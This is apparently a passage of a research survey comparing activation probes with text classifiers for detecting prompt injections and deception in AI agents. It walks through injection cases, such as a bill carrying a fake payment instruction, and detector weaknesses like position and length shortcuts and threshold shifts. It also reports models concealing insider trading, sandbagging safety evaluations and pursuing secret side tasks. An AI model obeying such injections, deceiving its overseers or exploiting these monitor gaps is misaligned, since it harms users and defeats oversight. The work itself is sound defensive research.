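*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own explanations helped predict its decisions more than another model's explanations did. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models predicted its decision on a similar case, with or without the explanation. The model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of the prediction errors, depending on the model family. An explanation by a model from another family that had made the same decision removed 28% to 33%. The difference favoured self-explanations in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

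Some of this advantage may come from reasoning the model wrote before explaining itself, but the Gemma models also showed the advantage without writing any such reasoning. The result suggests that models have some private information about how they decide. But it is a weak argument for probes, because the information was in the explanation, where any text monitor could use it. Monitoring is harder when a model has a reason to mislead.

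### Testing injection and deception

The Ashuach and Villuri studies concern correct answers and valid conclusions, not attacks. A model's activations could plausibly hold private information when it recalls a fact, because models learn different facts. Whether an injection succeeds may also depend on the particular model, but whether one is present does not.

*BASIS*, a 2026 paper that compares injection detection methods across several protected models, shows how easily the presence of an attack can be confused with the model's susceptibility to it. Three detectors gave identical scores whichever model they guarded, because they use only the text. Known-answer detection checks whether the model can still return an agreed key after processing a suspect text. It missed injections that the model resisted, so it measured susceptibility rather than the presence of an attack.

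A test for private information about injections in a model's activations would give several models the same agent tasks, with the same planted instructions, and record which models obeyed. The most informative texts are those with instructions that one model obeys and another resists. A detector that ignores which model is involved gives both cases the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. For a fair comparison, the outside readers should therefore use a separate classifier for each target model, trained on how that model responds. They should include a strong embedding, a probe on another model and a text monitor, all with the full text that the target processed.

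The harmless cases need as much care as the harmful ones. Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier using only a conversation's position and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation of injection probes. The comparison should include such a classifier, along with harmless copies of each conversation and harmless text formatted like an injection.

Comparing AUROCs wouldn't be enough, because two detectors with equal scores may catch different attacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a better measure. They train one classifier on a baseline representation together with the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference estimates what the activations add:

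$$I_{\mathcal V}(A \to L \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(L \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(L \mid B, A)$$

where $A$ stands for the activations and $B$ for the baseline. When they applied this to the encoder RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that had seemed to fade in later layers turned out to persist. What had faded was the part already available from the word itself.

For injections, the baseline should include another model's activations as well as an embedding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier on the embedding leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty about whether the target will obey. Adding another model's activations lowers this to 0.35, and adding the target's own lowers it to 0.30. The operator could then get most of the improvement over the embedding by running a separate language model, and only the last 0.05 bits would require access to the target.

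Deception is harder to test because the label has to depend on what the model believes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge whether an agent's report is deceptive by checking it against the record of what the agent observed and did, deliberately leaving out intent. They train probes on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processes other agents' transcripts. This is a sensible way to monitor agents, but anyone with the full record could in principle recover the label, so the test can't show whether activations hold information an outside reader can't get.

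A probe can also learn the wrong property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that in honest training examples the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a "truth" probe may have learned to detect either one. With one prompt, two probes that both classified new honest examples perfectly scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of trials, which was designed to distinguish the two properties.

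One way to avoid both problems is to train two copies of a model on 1,000 invented facts, such as the year a company was founded. For each fact, one copy learns that the year was 1987 and the other that it was 1989, assigned at random. The experimenter then instructs both copies to say 1987, so one copy says what it learned and the other knowingly contradicts what it learned. The wording and the required answer are the same for both copies, and each copy lies about half the time, so knowing which copy is speaking doesn't help identify the lies.

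A text monitor or a probe on an unrelated model should score 0.5 on this test. If a probe on the model's own activations scored higher on facts absent from the probe's training data, those activations would contain information that the other two methods couldn't get. An outside reader with a list of what each copy of the model had learned would still score 1.0, because the text and the training together determine every label.

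Planted facts might make the test too easy. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning often leaves conspicuous traces in activations, and that tools for finding these traces did not help with the naturally occurring behaviour they studied. A second version of the test should therefore use real facts that one model has learned correctly and another incorrectly.

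## Prompt injection: what probes and text classifiers detect

In principle, a classifier that reads only the text can detect an injected instruction as well as a probe can. But since 2024, researchers have reported near-perfect scores for probes on this task, sometimes higher than those of fine-tuned text classifiers. Later tests suggest that some of these probes were partly detecting other things, such as how far a conversation had progressed.

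### TaskTracker

An injection works by giving the model a new task. TaskTracker, the method that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, describe, tries to detect that change. It runs the protected model once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the retrieved document. Both times it adds a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and it takes the vector $h$ at the last token. The probe is a logistic regression on the difference:

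$$\Delta = h(\text{request} + \text{document}) - h(\text{request})$$

The training data contained about 418,000 clean examples and the same number with a non-malicious injected task, such as a trivia question. The test set used different documents and triggers, and its injected tasks included jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding problems. The best linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models.

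On this test set, a probe on the model Phi-3 14B scored 0.996, Microsoft's proprietary classifier Prompt Shields 0.988 and Prompt Guard 0.974. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, several languages and subtly worded injections, Prompt Shields scored 0.959, the probe 0.934 and Prompt Guard 0.728. Prompt Shields had been trained on data similar to the private set, and retraining the probe on such data raised its score to 0.989. This gain was larger than the gap between the probe and Prompt Shields, so training data mattered more than which of the two was used.

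In another test, the clean and injected documents contained the same questions. The injected documents told the model to answer them, while the clean ones worked them into the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). A probe on an early layer of a small Phi-3 model scored 0.577, and one on a later layer scored 0.997. The later layers evidently represent more than the topic. However, every injection began with the same request to answer, which a text classifier could also learn to recognize.

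The user's request also affects the result. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked the model Mixtral to summarise old chat logs, which are full of instructions. The version of TaskTracker they used outputs a distance, which averaged 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. The logs averaged 1.15 when the request merely described them as a conversation, and 0.54 when it included an emphatic instruction to ignore any instructions in them. A classifier that embeds only the document would give each log the same score in both cases. An encoder that also receives the request could, in principle, distinguish the two cases.

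### PIShield

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method. A language model processes the untrusted document without the user's request, and a logistic regression classifies the model's activation vector at the last token. The idea is that ordinary data seldom contains instructions, so any instruction is suspicious. They trained the classifier on 20,000 texts, half with injected instructions, and chose the layer whose vectors gave the highest accuracy on texts held back from training.

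By default, PIShield processes the document with a separate Llama-3.1-8B, whichever model the application uses, so it can work as an other-model probe.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Llama's activations | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| TaskTracker | Change in activations | 27.4% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard | Text (fine-tuned classifier) | 40.3% | 8.7% |
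| PIGuard | Text (fine-tuned classifier) | 0.7% | 70.2% |
| PromptArmor | Text (prompted language model) | 1.3% | 45.9% |

These are averages over six harmless datasets and eight sets of attacks. PIShield's lead is large, but some of it may come from the test conditions. Zou and colleagues included documents of up to 10,000 words in PIShield's training data, and two of the harmless datasets consist of long documents. TaskTracker flagged 86% of the documents in one and 71% in the other, compared with at most 5% in the datasets of short documents. Detectors that could not process a long document received it in pieces, and the whole document was flagged if any piece was.

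PIShield's design may also cause false alarms on harmless documents that contain instructions, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. Many harmless documents do, such as a setup guide or an email asking a colleague to book a room.

### Exposure probes

Injections are harder to detect in agents because they can arrive at any point in a long session. Dong and colleagues studied this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, messaging and travel applications and plants attacks in the data an agent retrieves. They call their detectors exposure probes because a positive label means only that the latest tool result has exposed the agent to an injection.

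Dong and colleagues trained the probes on eight combinations of application, attack wording and system prompt. In the strictest test, where all three were new, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the test results. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations did about as well on other models' sessions as those models' own probes did, so detecting exposure doesn't seem to require the protected model's activations.

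A model can internally represent an injection and still follow it. Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged an injection, all from settings where Qwen3-8B was especially vulnerable, and had GPT-5.4 judge the model's written reasoning and next action. In 47.0% of turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not act defensively. In 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in the remaining 22.1%, the model recognised it and acted safely. A text monitor reading the reasoning could have detected the risk in the first group. The second group is a stronger argument for using a probe, but even there the injected text was in the tool result, where an external monitor could have found it.

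The probe can also trigger a defence. When it flagged a turn, Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. The success rate of the hardest attacks against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Inserting the warning at every turn was about as effective against attacks, but the agent completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the warning was inserted only at flagged turns. An accurate text classifier could trigger the same warning.

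### Shortcuts

A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe has learned to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing sessions through the model and planted attacks in them. When the attack was a banner on the screenshot, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998.

Li and colleagues then replaced the text on the banner, keeping its position, size, font and colour, and scored the results with the same probe.

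| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious banner from gibberish, so it seems to have responded mainly to extra text appearing on the screen. It may also have picked up some of the meaning, because it scored the attack above the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 test sessions. Twenty sessions and five different harmless instructions are too few to tell how much of the meaning it picked up.

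Li and colleagues also hid attacks in the page's underlying text and in tool results, where the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier on four numbers scored 1.000 in both cases, but one of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and a clean copy of it, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A real monitor has no clean copy, so the classifier isn't a usable detector, and its perfect score reflects a flaw in the test. In a more informative comparison with harmless text of similar length, the probes scored the harmless text above the attack more often than not, with AUROCs of about 0.36.

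Dong and colleagues found that with more training data, the gap between the probe's scores on training data and in new settings narrowed. They interpret this as less reliance on shortcuts. However, a shortcut that works equally well in both produces no gap.

Kale and Vishwanath found a shortcut of this kind in AgentDojo. In the standard evaluation, the positives are the moments just after an agent receives an injection, and the negatives are the other moments in the same attacked sessions. Injections arrive at predictable points and make tool outputs longer, so their classifier using only seven numbers for conversation position and text lengths scored nearly as high as the probes (0.91 to 0.98, against 0.97 to 1.00). With only the four position numbers, it scored 0.80 to 0.86.

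This may also explain a disagreement about base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on which PIShield worked well, and concluded that instruction training is important for detection. Dong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 for probes on two base Qwen models, and concluded that models already encode exposure before that training. The studies used different models and inputs, but base models can also represent position and length, so the Qwen probes may have succeeded partly by using these as a shortcut.

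### Matched negatives

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 sessions from each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. For each attack, they built several test cases at the same point in the same task. In one example, the agent opens a bill that it has to pay:

- In the **real attack**, the bill contains a formatted block, supposedly from the user, that asks for a payment to the attacker's account.
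- The **clean twin** is the same bill without the block.
- The **look-alike** has a block with the same format, but the message only says that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The **harmless instruction** is an ordinary sentence meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The **plain-text attack** asks for the payment without the formatted block.

They then trained a new probe with matched negatives. For each formatted attack, they added its clean twin and a look-alike to the harmless training examples. They also added every moment from sessions without attacks to the harmless examples, and plain-text attacks to the positives. They trained their word-count classifier on the same data. It receives only the latest tool output, so it can't use the position in the conversation.

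The table gives the median share of cases that each detector flagged at its default threshold, first in applications it had trained on and then in new ones.

| Test case | Standard probe | Probe with matched negatives | Word counts with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% / 70% | 17% / 6% | 8% / 0% |
| Look-alike | 98% / 94% | 11% / 10% | 4% / 0% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% / 82% | 33% / 15% | 11% / 0% |
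| Plain-text attack | 98% / 95% | 96% / 58% | 85% / 0% |

The standard probe flagged most of the harmless cases. But it had learned more than the shortcut, because it still tended to score an attack above its clean counterpart, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. Matched negatives raised the median to 0.98.

The two kinds of matched negatives fixed different problems. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced their share from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. Adding as many clean moments from other points in the sessions helped much less than adding twins, so the matching itself was important. (The starting figures come from the new probe's type of classifier trained on the standard data, so they differ from those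 in the table.)

The probe only partly learned to ignore formatting. All the look-alikes in its training data used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless messages into two other attack formats, the probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. An operator would need to train the probe on look-alikes in every known attack format, and might still get false alarms from new formats.

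A different training method increased the number of attacks caught more than better training data did. Kale and Vishwanath tested on attacks the agent had obeyed, with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the standard probe caught a median of 79% of these attacks. Changing the linear classifier's training method raised this to 91% on the same data, and matched negatives then raised it to 95%.

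### Word counts and thresholds

In familiar applications, the word-count classifier with matched negatives caught a median of 100% of successful attacks, compared with 95% for the probe, and flagged fewer harmless cases than the probe did. The probe did better only on plain-text attacks.

In new applications, the comparison depends on whether the threshold is carried over from the training applications, where it flags 1% of normal tool outputs, or set locally to flag 1% of those in the new application. Setting a local threshold requires no examples of attacks.

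| Detector, in new applications | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Successful attacks caught, carried-over threshold | Successful attacks caught, local threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.90 | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched negatives | 0.92 | 82% | 74% |
| Word counts, standard data | 1.00 | 33% | 99% |
| Word counts with matched negatives | 0.99 | 38% | 87% |

With a carried-over threshold, word counts missed most attacks despite their nearly perfect AUROC.

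AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a shift in their values causes a fixed threshold to miss attacks. Suppose harmless outputs in the training applications score between −6 and −2, attacks score between 1 and 4, and the threshold is 0. In a new application, every score is lower by 5, so harmless outputs score between −11 and −7 and attacks between −4 and −1. Every attack still scores above every harmless output, so the AUROC is still 1.0, but the old threshold misses all the attacks. A threshold of −5 would catch them all.

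The word-count scores seem to have shifted in this way. A probable cause is that the classifier had also learned weights for the vocabulary of its training applications, such as the banking terms that surround a fraudulent payment request. Those words are rare in a travel application, so they add almost nothing to the score. The probe's scores fell less in new applications, but enough that it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks there.

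The probe reached 82% with the carried-over threshold, but it also flagged between 1% and 7% of normal outputs in the new applications, depending on the model, instead of the intended 1%. If 1% of traffic were attacks, it would send 37,000 of every million outputs to a second check, compared with 21,000 under the local threshold.

The standard probe also caught more successful attacks than the probe with matched negatives when both used a local threshold. The standard probe's shortcut causes little harm at a threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs, because most clean twins score below it. Matched negatives matter more to an operator who uses a looser threshold or whose traffic contains many harmless instructions.

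AgentDojo probably overstates how well word counts would work against real attackers. Its attacks use the same few templates in every application, so phrases from training reappear in the test, whereas an attacker can easily reword a template. With matched negatives, removing the formatted block lowered AUROC in new applications from 0.99 to 0.78 for word counts and from 0.92 to 0.85 for the probe.

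The probe's results also differ widely between models, which the medians don't show. With matched negatives and a carried-over threshold, it caught 94% of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B in new applications but only 69% on Gemma-4-31B (95% confidence interval 43% to 90%).

### Present or successful

An operator may care more about whether the model will obey an injection than about whether one is present. Gupta and Tembey compared how five internal signals respond to successful and failed attacks. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and compared each group of attacks with the same 1,000 harmless documents.

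Two of the signals are versions of PIShield and Dong's exposure probe. A third, the J-lens, translates a model's vectors into words the model may be about to use, and a classifier checks these for words such as "injection" and "fraud". Role Confusion measures how much the model represents the untrusted text as though it were a system instruction.

Attention Tracker uses attention weights, which determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. A layer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, called heads. The method selects heads that turn away from the user's task when an injection is present. At the end of the prompt, it compares the total weight on the task, $A_{\text{task}}$, with the weight on the untrusted text, $A_{\text{text}}$:

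$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{task}}}{A_{\text{task}} + A_{\text{text}}}$$

The final score uses the average of this fraction over the selected heads. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless documents.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
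| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject. Attention Tracker was much better at detecting successful attacks, which makes sense because a model can only follow an injected instruction if information from it reaches the reply.

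This explanation doesn't fully account for the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it was trained on whether an injection was present and reads a vector at the end of the prompt, yet it was better at detecting successful attacks. Similarly, for four of Kale and Vishwanath's six models, the attacks that the probe missed in new applications had succeeded much less often than the ones it caught. Which attacks a presence probe detects therefore depends on its training examples as well as its label.

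The successful and failed attacks also differed in their text. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions containing an extra directive. These stronger versions made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and 7% of those on Qwen. Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about 0.25 for both models, so the directive probably explains little of it. The exposure probe's advantage was 0.24 on Gemma and 0.06 on Qwen, so the directive may explain more of that difference between successful and failed attacks.

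Researchers can also train probes directly on whether an attack succeeds. Gupta and Tembey report that a presence detector in BASIS had a perfect AUROC, but only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. A detector trained on success reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues' linear probes on Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo predicted eventual success less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure.

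### What an outside encoder could match

An outside encoder could match a probe at detecting whether an injection is present, as long as it receives the user's request as well as the document. PIShield has the narrower target of detecting an instruction anywhere in the document, which requires only the document.

Predicting whether an attack will succeed before the model replies is harder, because an encoder needs labelled outcomes for each model. Attention Tracker didn't need them. Gupta and Tembey selected its attention heads using only 30 ordinary sentences and 30 simple injections, and it detected successful attacks on Qwen with an AUROC of 0.949. Its score measures how the protected model processes the text, so an encoder has no equivalent signal. This is the best evidence here for reading the protected model's internals, but Gupta and Tembey didn't train an outside classifier on the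 same outcomes, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### A fair test against frozen embeddings

None of these six studies tested a classifier on frozen embeddings. Their external detectors were fine-tuned classifiers, prompted language models and word counts. Ayub and Majumdar (2024) did test classifiers on frozen embeddings, but they used a random split of data mostly from one dataset, so their results can't replace the missing tests.

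Kale and Vishwanath's sessions would be a good starting point for testing an embedding classifier. The classifier should train on the same matched negatives as the probe, because these changed the false alarm rates so much that a comparison with different training data would mean little. One version should use the latest tool output alone, as in the word-count test, and another should add the user's request. Encoding the request and the output separately would let the classifier compare the two, much as TaskTracker compares activations. Long outputs would need splitting into chunks, with the threshold adjusted for the number of chunks.

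The attacks in the test should use wording absent from the training data. Otherwise word counts may beat both the probe and the embedding, and the result would be weak evidence about real attacks. Rewording should favour embeddings over word counts, but embeddings also represent the topic strongly, so their scores may shift between applications just as the word-count scores did. The test should therefore include results for both carried-over and local thresholds, with the false-positive rate each one actually produces. As in the test for private information, one of the external detectors should be a probe on another language model's activations.

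Finally, the test needs many more successful attacks. In familiar applications, Kale and Vishwanath had only 48 to 163 per model. With 100 independent attacks, a measured catch rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the margin is wider when attacks share tasks. Detecting a difference of a few points between a probe and an embedding would take thousands of attacks spread over many tasks.

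## Deception: probes against readers of the transcript

An injected instruction appears in the text, but the text may not show that a statement is a lie. As in the earlier example of the hidden goal, the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Activations therefore have the best chance of adding information beyond the text when the task is to detect deception.

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which nobody can label without knowing more about the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to detect. Lies about well-known facts are nearly as easy, because researchers can assume that any competent model has learned those facts. Researchers train deception probes almost entirely on these two easier kinds, which leaves open whether the probes also detect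 lies that the transcript doesn't reveal.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set used contrast pairs, each made of two texts that differed only in the instruction. Both texts presented the same simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's own reply, but one instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each reply, which usually determine whether the statement is true. A second training set used short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie.

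They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as Llama concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

That 1% makes the probe look better than it is, because the chats had nothing to do with deception. The probe scored those chats much lower than honest replies in the deception scenarios, so it was partly detecting text about deception. An operator whose honest traffic includes discussions of fraud or secrecy should expect more false alarms. Injection probes trained without matched negatives have the same problem.

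The researchers also gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, although the researchers had put more work into the probe. This comparison did not test hidden lies, because the deception in these datasets was visible in the transcript or in Llama's written reasoning, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered their probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

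A more direct way to measure what a probe adds is to run the same text monitor with and without the probe's scores. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) did this and found gains that it calls "weak but encouraging". On the one dataset where the visible text is enough to determine the answer, adding the scores made the monitor perform worse, since they could mostly only introduce errors.

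### Lies that probes rank backwards

Probes built from honest and deceptive instructions do badly on some other kinds of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes built this way on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689 but was 0.374 on the known-facts part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say is true. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

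To find out what affected performance, they trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the layer only 2.7%. They then wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The pair about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK's known facts to 0.697.

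Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an operator should decide which kind of deception matters most and choose a probe for it. The best single probe improved the mean AUROC by 0.032, while using the best specialised probe for each dataset improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they used the test results to pick the probe for each dataset. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that specialised probes often still help when the operator knows the kind of deception in advance, but real operators may not know it.

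The activations contained enough information for probes to do well. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that success may come from shortcuts in the datasets, and a text classifier trained the same way might have done as well, but Natarajan and colleagues didn't test one.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger reversal. They trained several kinds of probe on fabricated statements and tested them on cases where a model falsely denied knowing something hazardous. Most AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half the test cases reached about 0.95 on the other half. Reversing the first probes' scores would have made them good detectors, but an operator without labelled examples wouldn't know to do that.

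*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* suggests that the probes transfer poorly because they put large weights on surface features of their training data. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that was restricted to a few of the main directions of variation in the training activations did nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Choosing the right directions is hard, however. A language model that judged each direction by its most extreme examples closed 78% of the gap for insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance.

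Role-play exposes some of the features that probes confuse with truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half of the answers were given in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. The user receives the same false statement whether or not role-play is considered lying.

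At first, most earlier probes separated the two groups of answers well, but every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could separate the groups by the instruction alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when the rule asked for square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 was "(13)" and the wrong answer was "[11]".

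The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. One of the probes, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), uses the model's activations when it answers that question about its previous reply.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
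| Follow-up question (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The older probes seem to have learned partly whether the model was following instructions, much like the "truth" probes discussed earlier. Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, so that being honest and following instructions no longer go together. It had an AUROC of at least 0.900 on all three models. Other such confusions probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the follow-up probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction.

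None of this gives activations an advantage over text. Any competent text monitor knows that the Earth is round.

### FIBS

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to fix these failures with much more varied training data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood in the final reply. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

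About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a final reply of "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" is honest if the original answer was true and a lie if it was false, so the label depends on both the original answer and the final reply, as in the earlier example of the agent that reports on a deleted file.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe, all of which use six layers. The sizes and scores here are for Qwen3.5-397B, and the scores are AUROCs on FIBS transcripts held back from training. For the first two kinds, the score is an average over the separate layers.

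| Probe | How it works | Learned values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | A linear probe per layer on the last token | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | A small neural network per layer on the last token | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | Uses averages and covariances over the tokens of the last exchange | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | A small transformer over the tokens and layers of the last exchange | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

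They then applied the probes to agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some sessions, the agent had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. The detector had to distinguish steps taken after the agent began this side task from its earlier steps and from all steps in honest sessions. As described earlier, the researchers asked the agent a question after each step and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

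The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These leads are small, but the gap on BashArena was much larger at a strict threshold. The next table compares the EFC probe with a text monitor on the same BashArena steps. For each agent, the text monitor is whichever of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and the agent's own model had the highest AUROC.

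| Agent | Text monitor | AUROC, monitor / probe | Recall at 1% false positives, monitor / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 / 0.980 | 35% / 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 / 0.972 | 51% / 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 0.978 / 0.991 | 76% / 92% |

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few honest steps with the highest scores. Text monitors gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and some monitors gave 100 to more than 1% of the honest steps. For those monitors, the only threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% is one that flags nothing.

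Probes on small models were much worse. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the agent, the EFC probe caught 14% of side-task steps on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate. More training data helped on the three largest models, and performance was still improving when the full dataset was used.

### What the text monitors were missing

The probe could draw on information that the text monitors didn't have. The monitors received the user's request and the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's reasoning or the instructions that contained the side task. The agent's model had processed those instructions, so they could affect the activations that the probe used. Steps before the start of the side task had the same instructions and counted as harmless, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the instructions. But honest sessions had no such instructions,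 which must have made those sessions easier to recognise. For Kimi K3, the model's earlier reasoning also remained in the input when the researchers ran the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. That is a reasonable way to test for the future, but it doesn't show that a probe will do better for an operator who can monitor the reasoning today.

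Refusals also distorted the results for the strongest commercial monitors. Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked 3,434 of 21,720 requests about Qwen's steps on SHADE-Arena, including about half of the side-task steps and 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers treated a refusal as the highest suspicion score, which again makes a 1% false-positive rate impossible, so they reported these monitors separately from their main chart. At a 5% false-positive rate, Haiku 5.5 caught 89% of Nemotron's side-task steps and the best probe caught 79%. GPT-6.1 Sol and the best probe performed about equally on Kimi K3, while the EFC probe did far better than every commercial monitor on Qwen.

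The probe's small AUROC lead on BashArena also depends on the question the agent is asked. The researchers used "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because a more general question caused false alarms in long sessions. With the general question, the AUROC of the probes on Qwen3.5-397B fell by 0.03 to 0.06, several times their lead over Haiku.

### Training or activations?

The probes were trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, while the text monitors had only a prompt. Any advantage the probes had could therefore come from the training rather than the activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how large the effect of training can be.

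In Raghav's experiment, one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds. Before the first agent writes each output, the detector has to predict whether that output will contain the secret. Leaking the secret is rule-breaking rather than a knowing falsehood, but it raises the same question about monitoring. Raghav compares each output only with others from the same scenario and round, so a detector can't score well just by learning when leaks tend to happen.

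| Detector, on Qwen3-32B | Trained on labelled outputs? | AUROC on test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Yes | 0.98 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.96 |
| Commercial text monitor | No | 0.75 |

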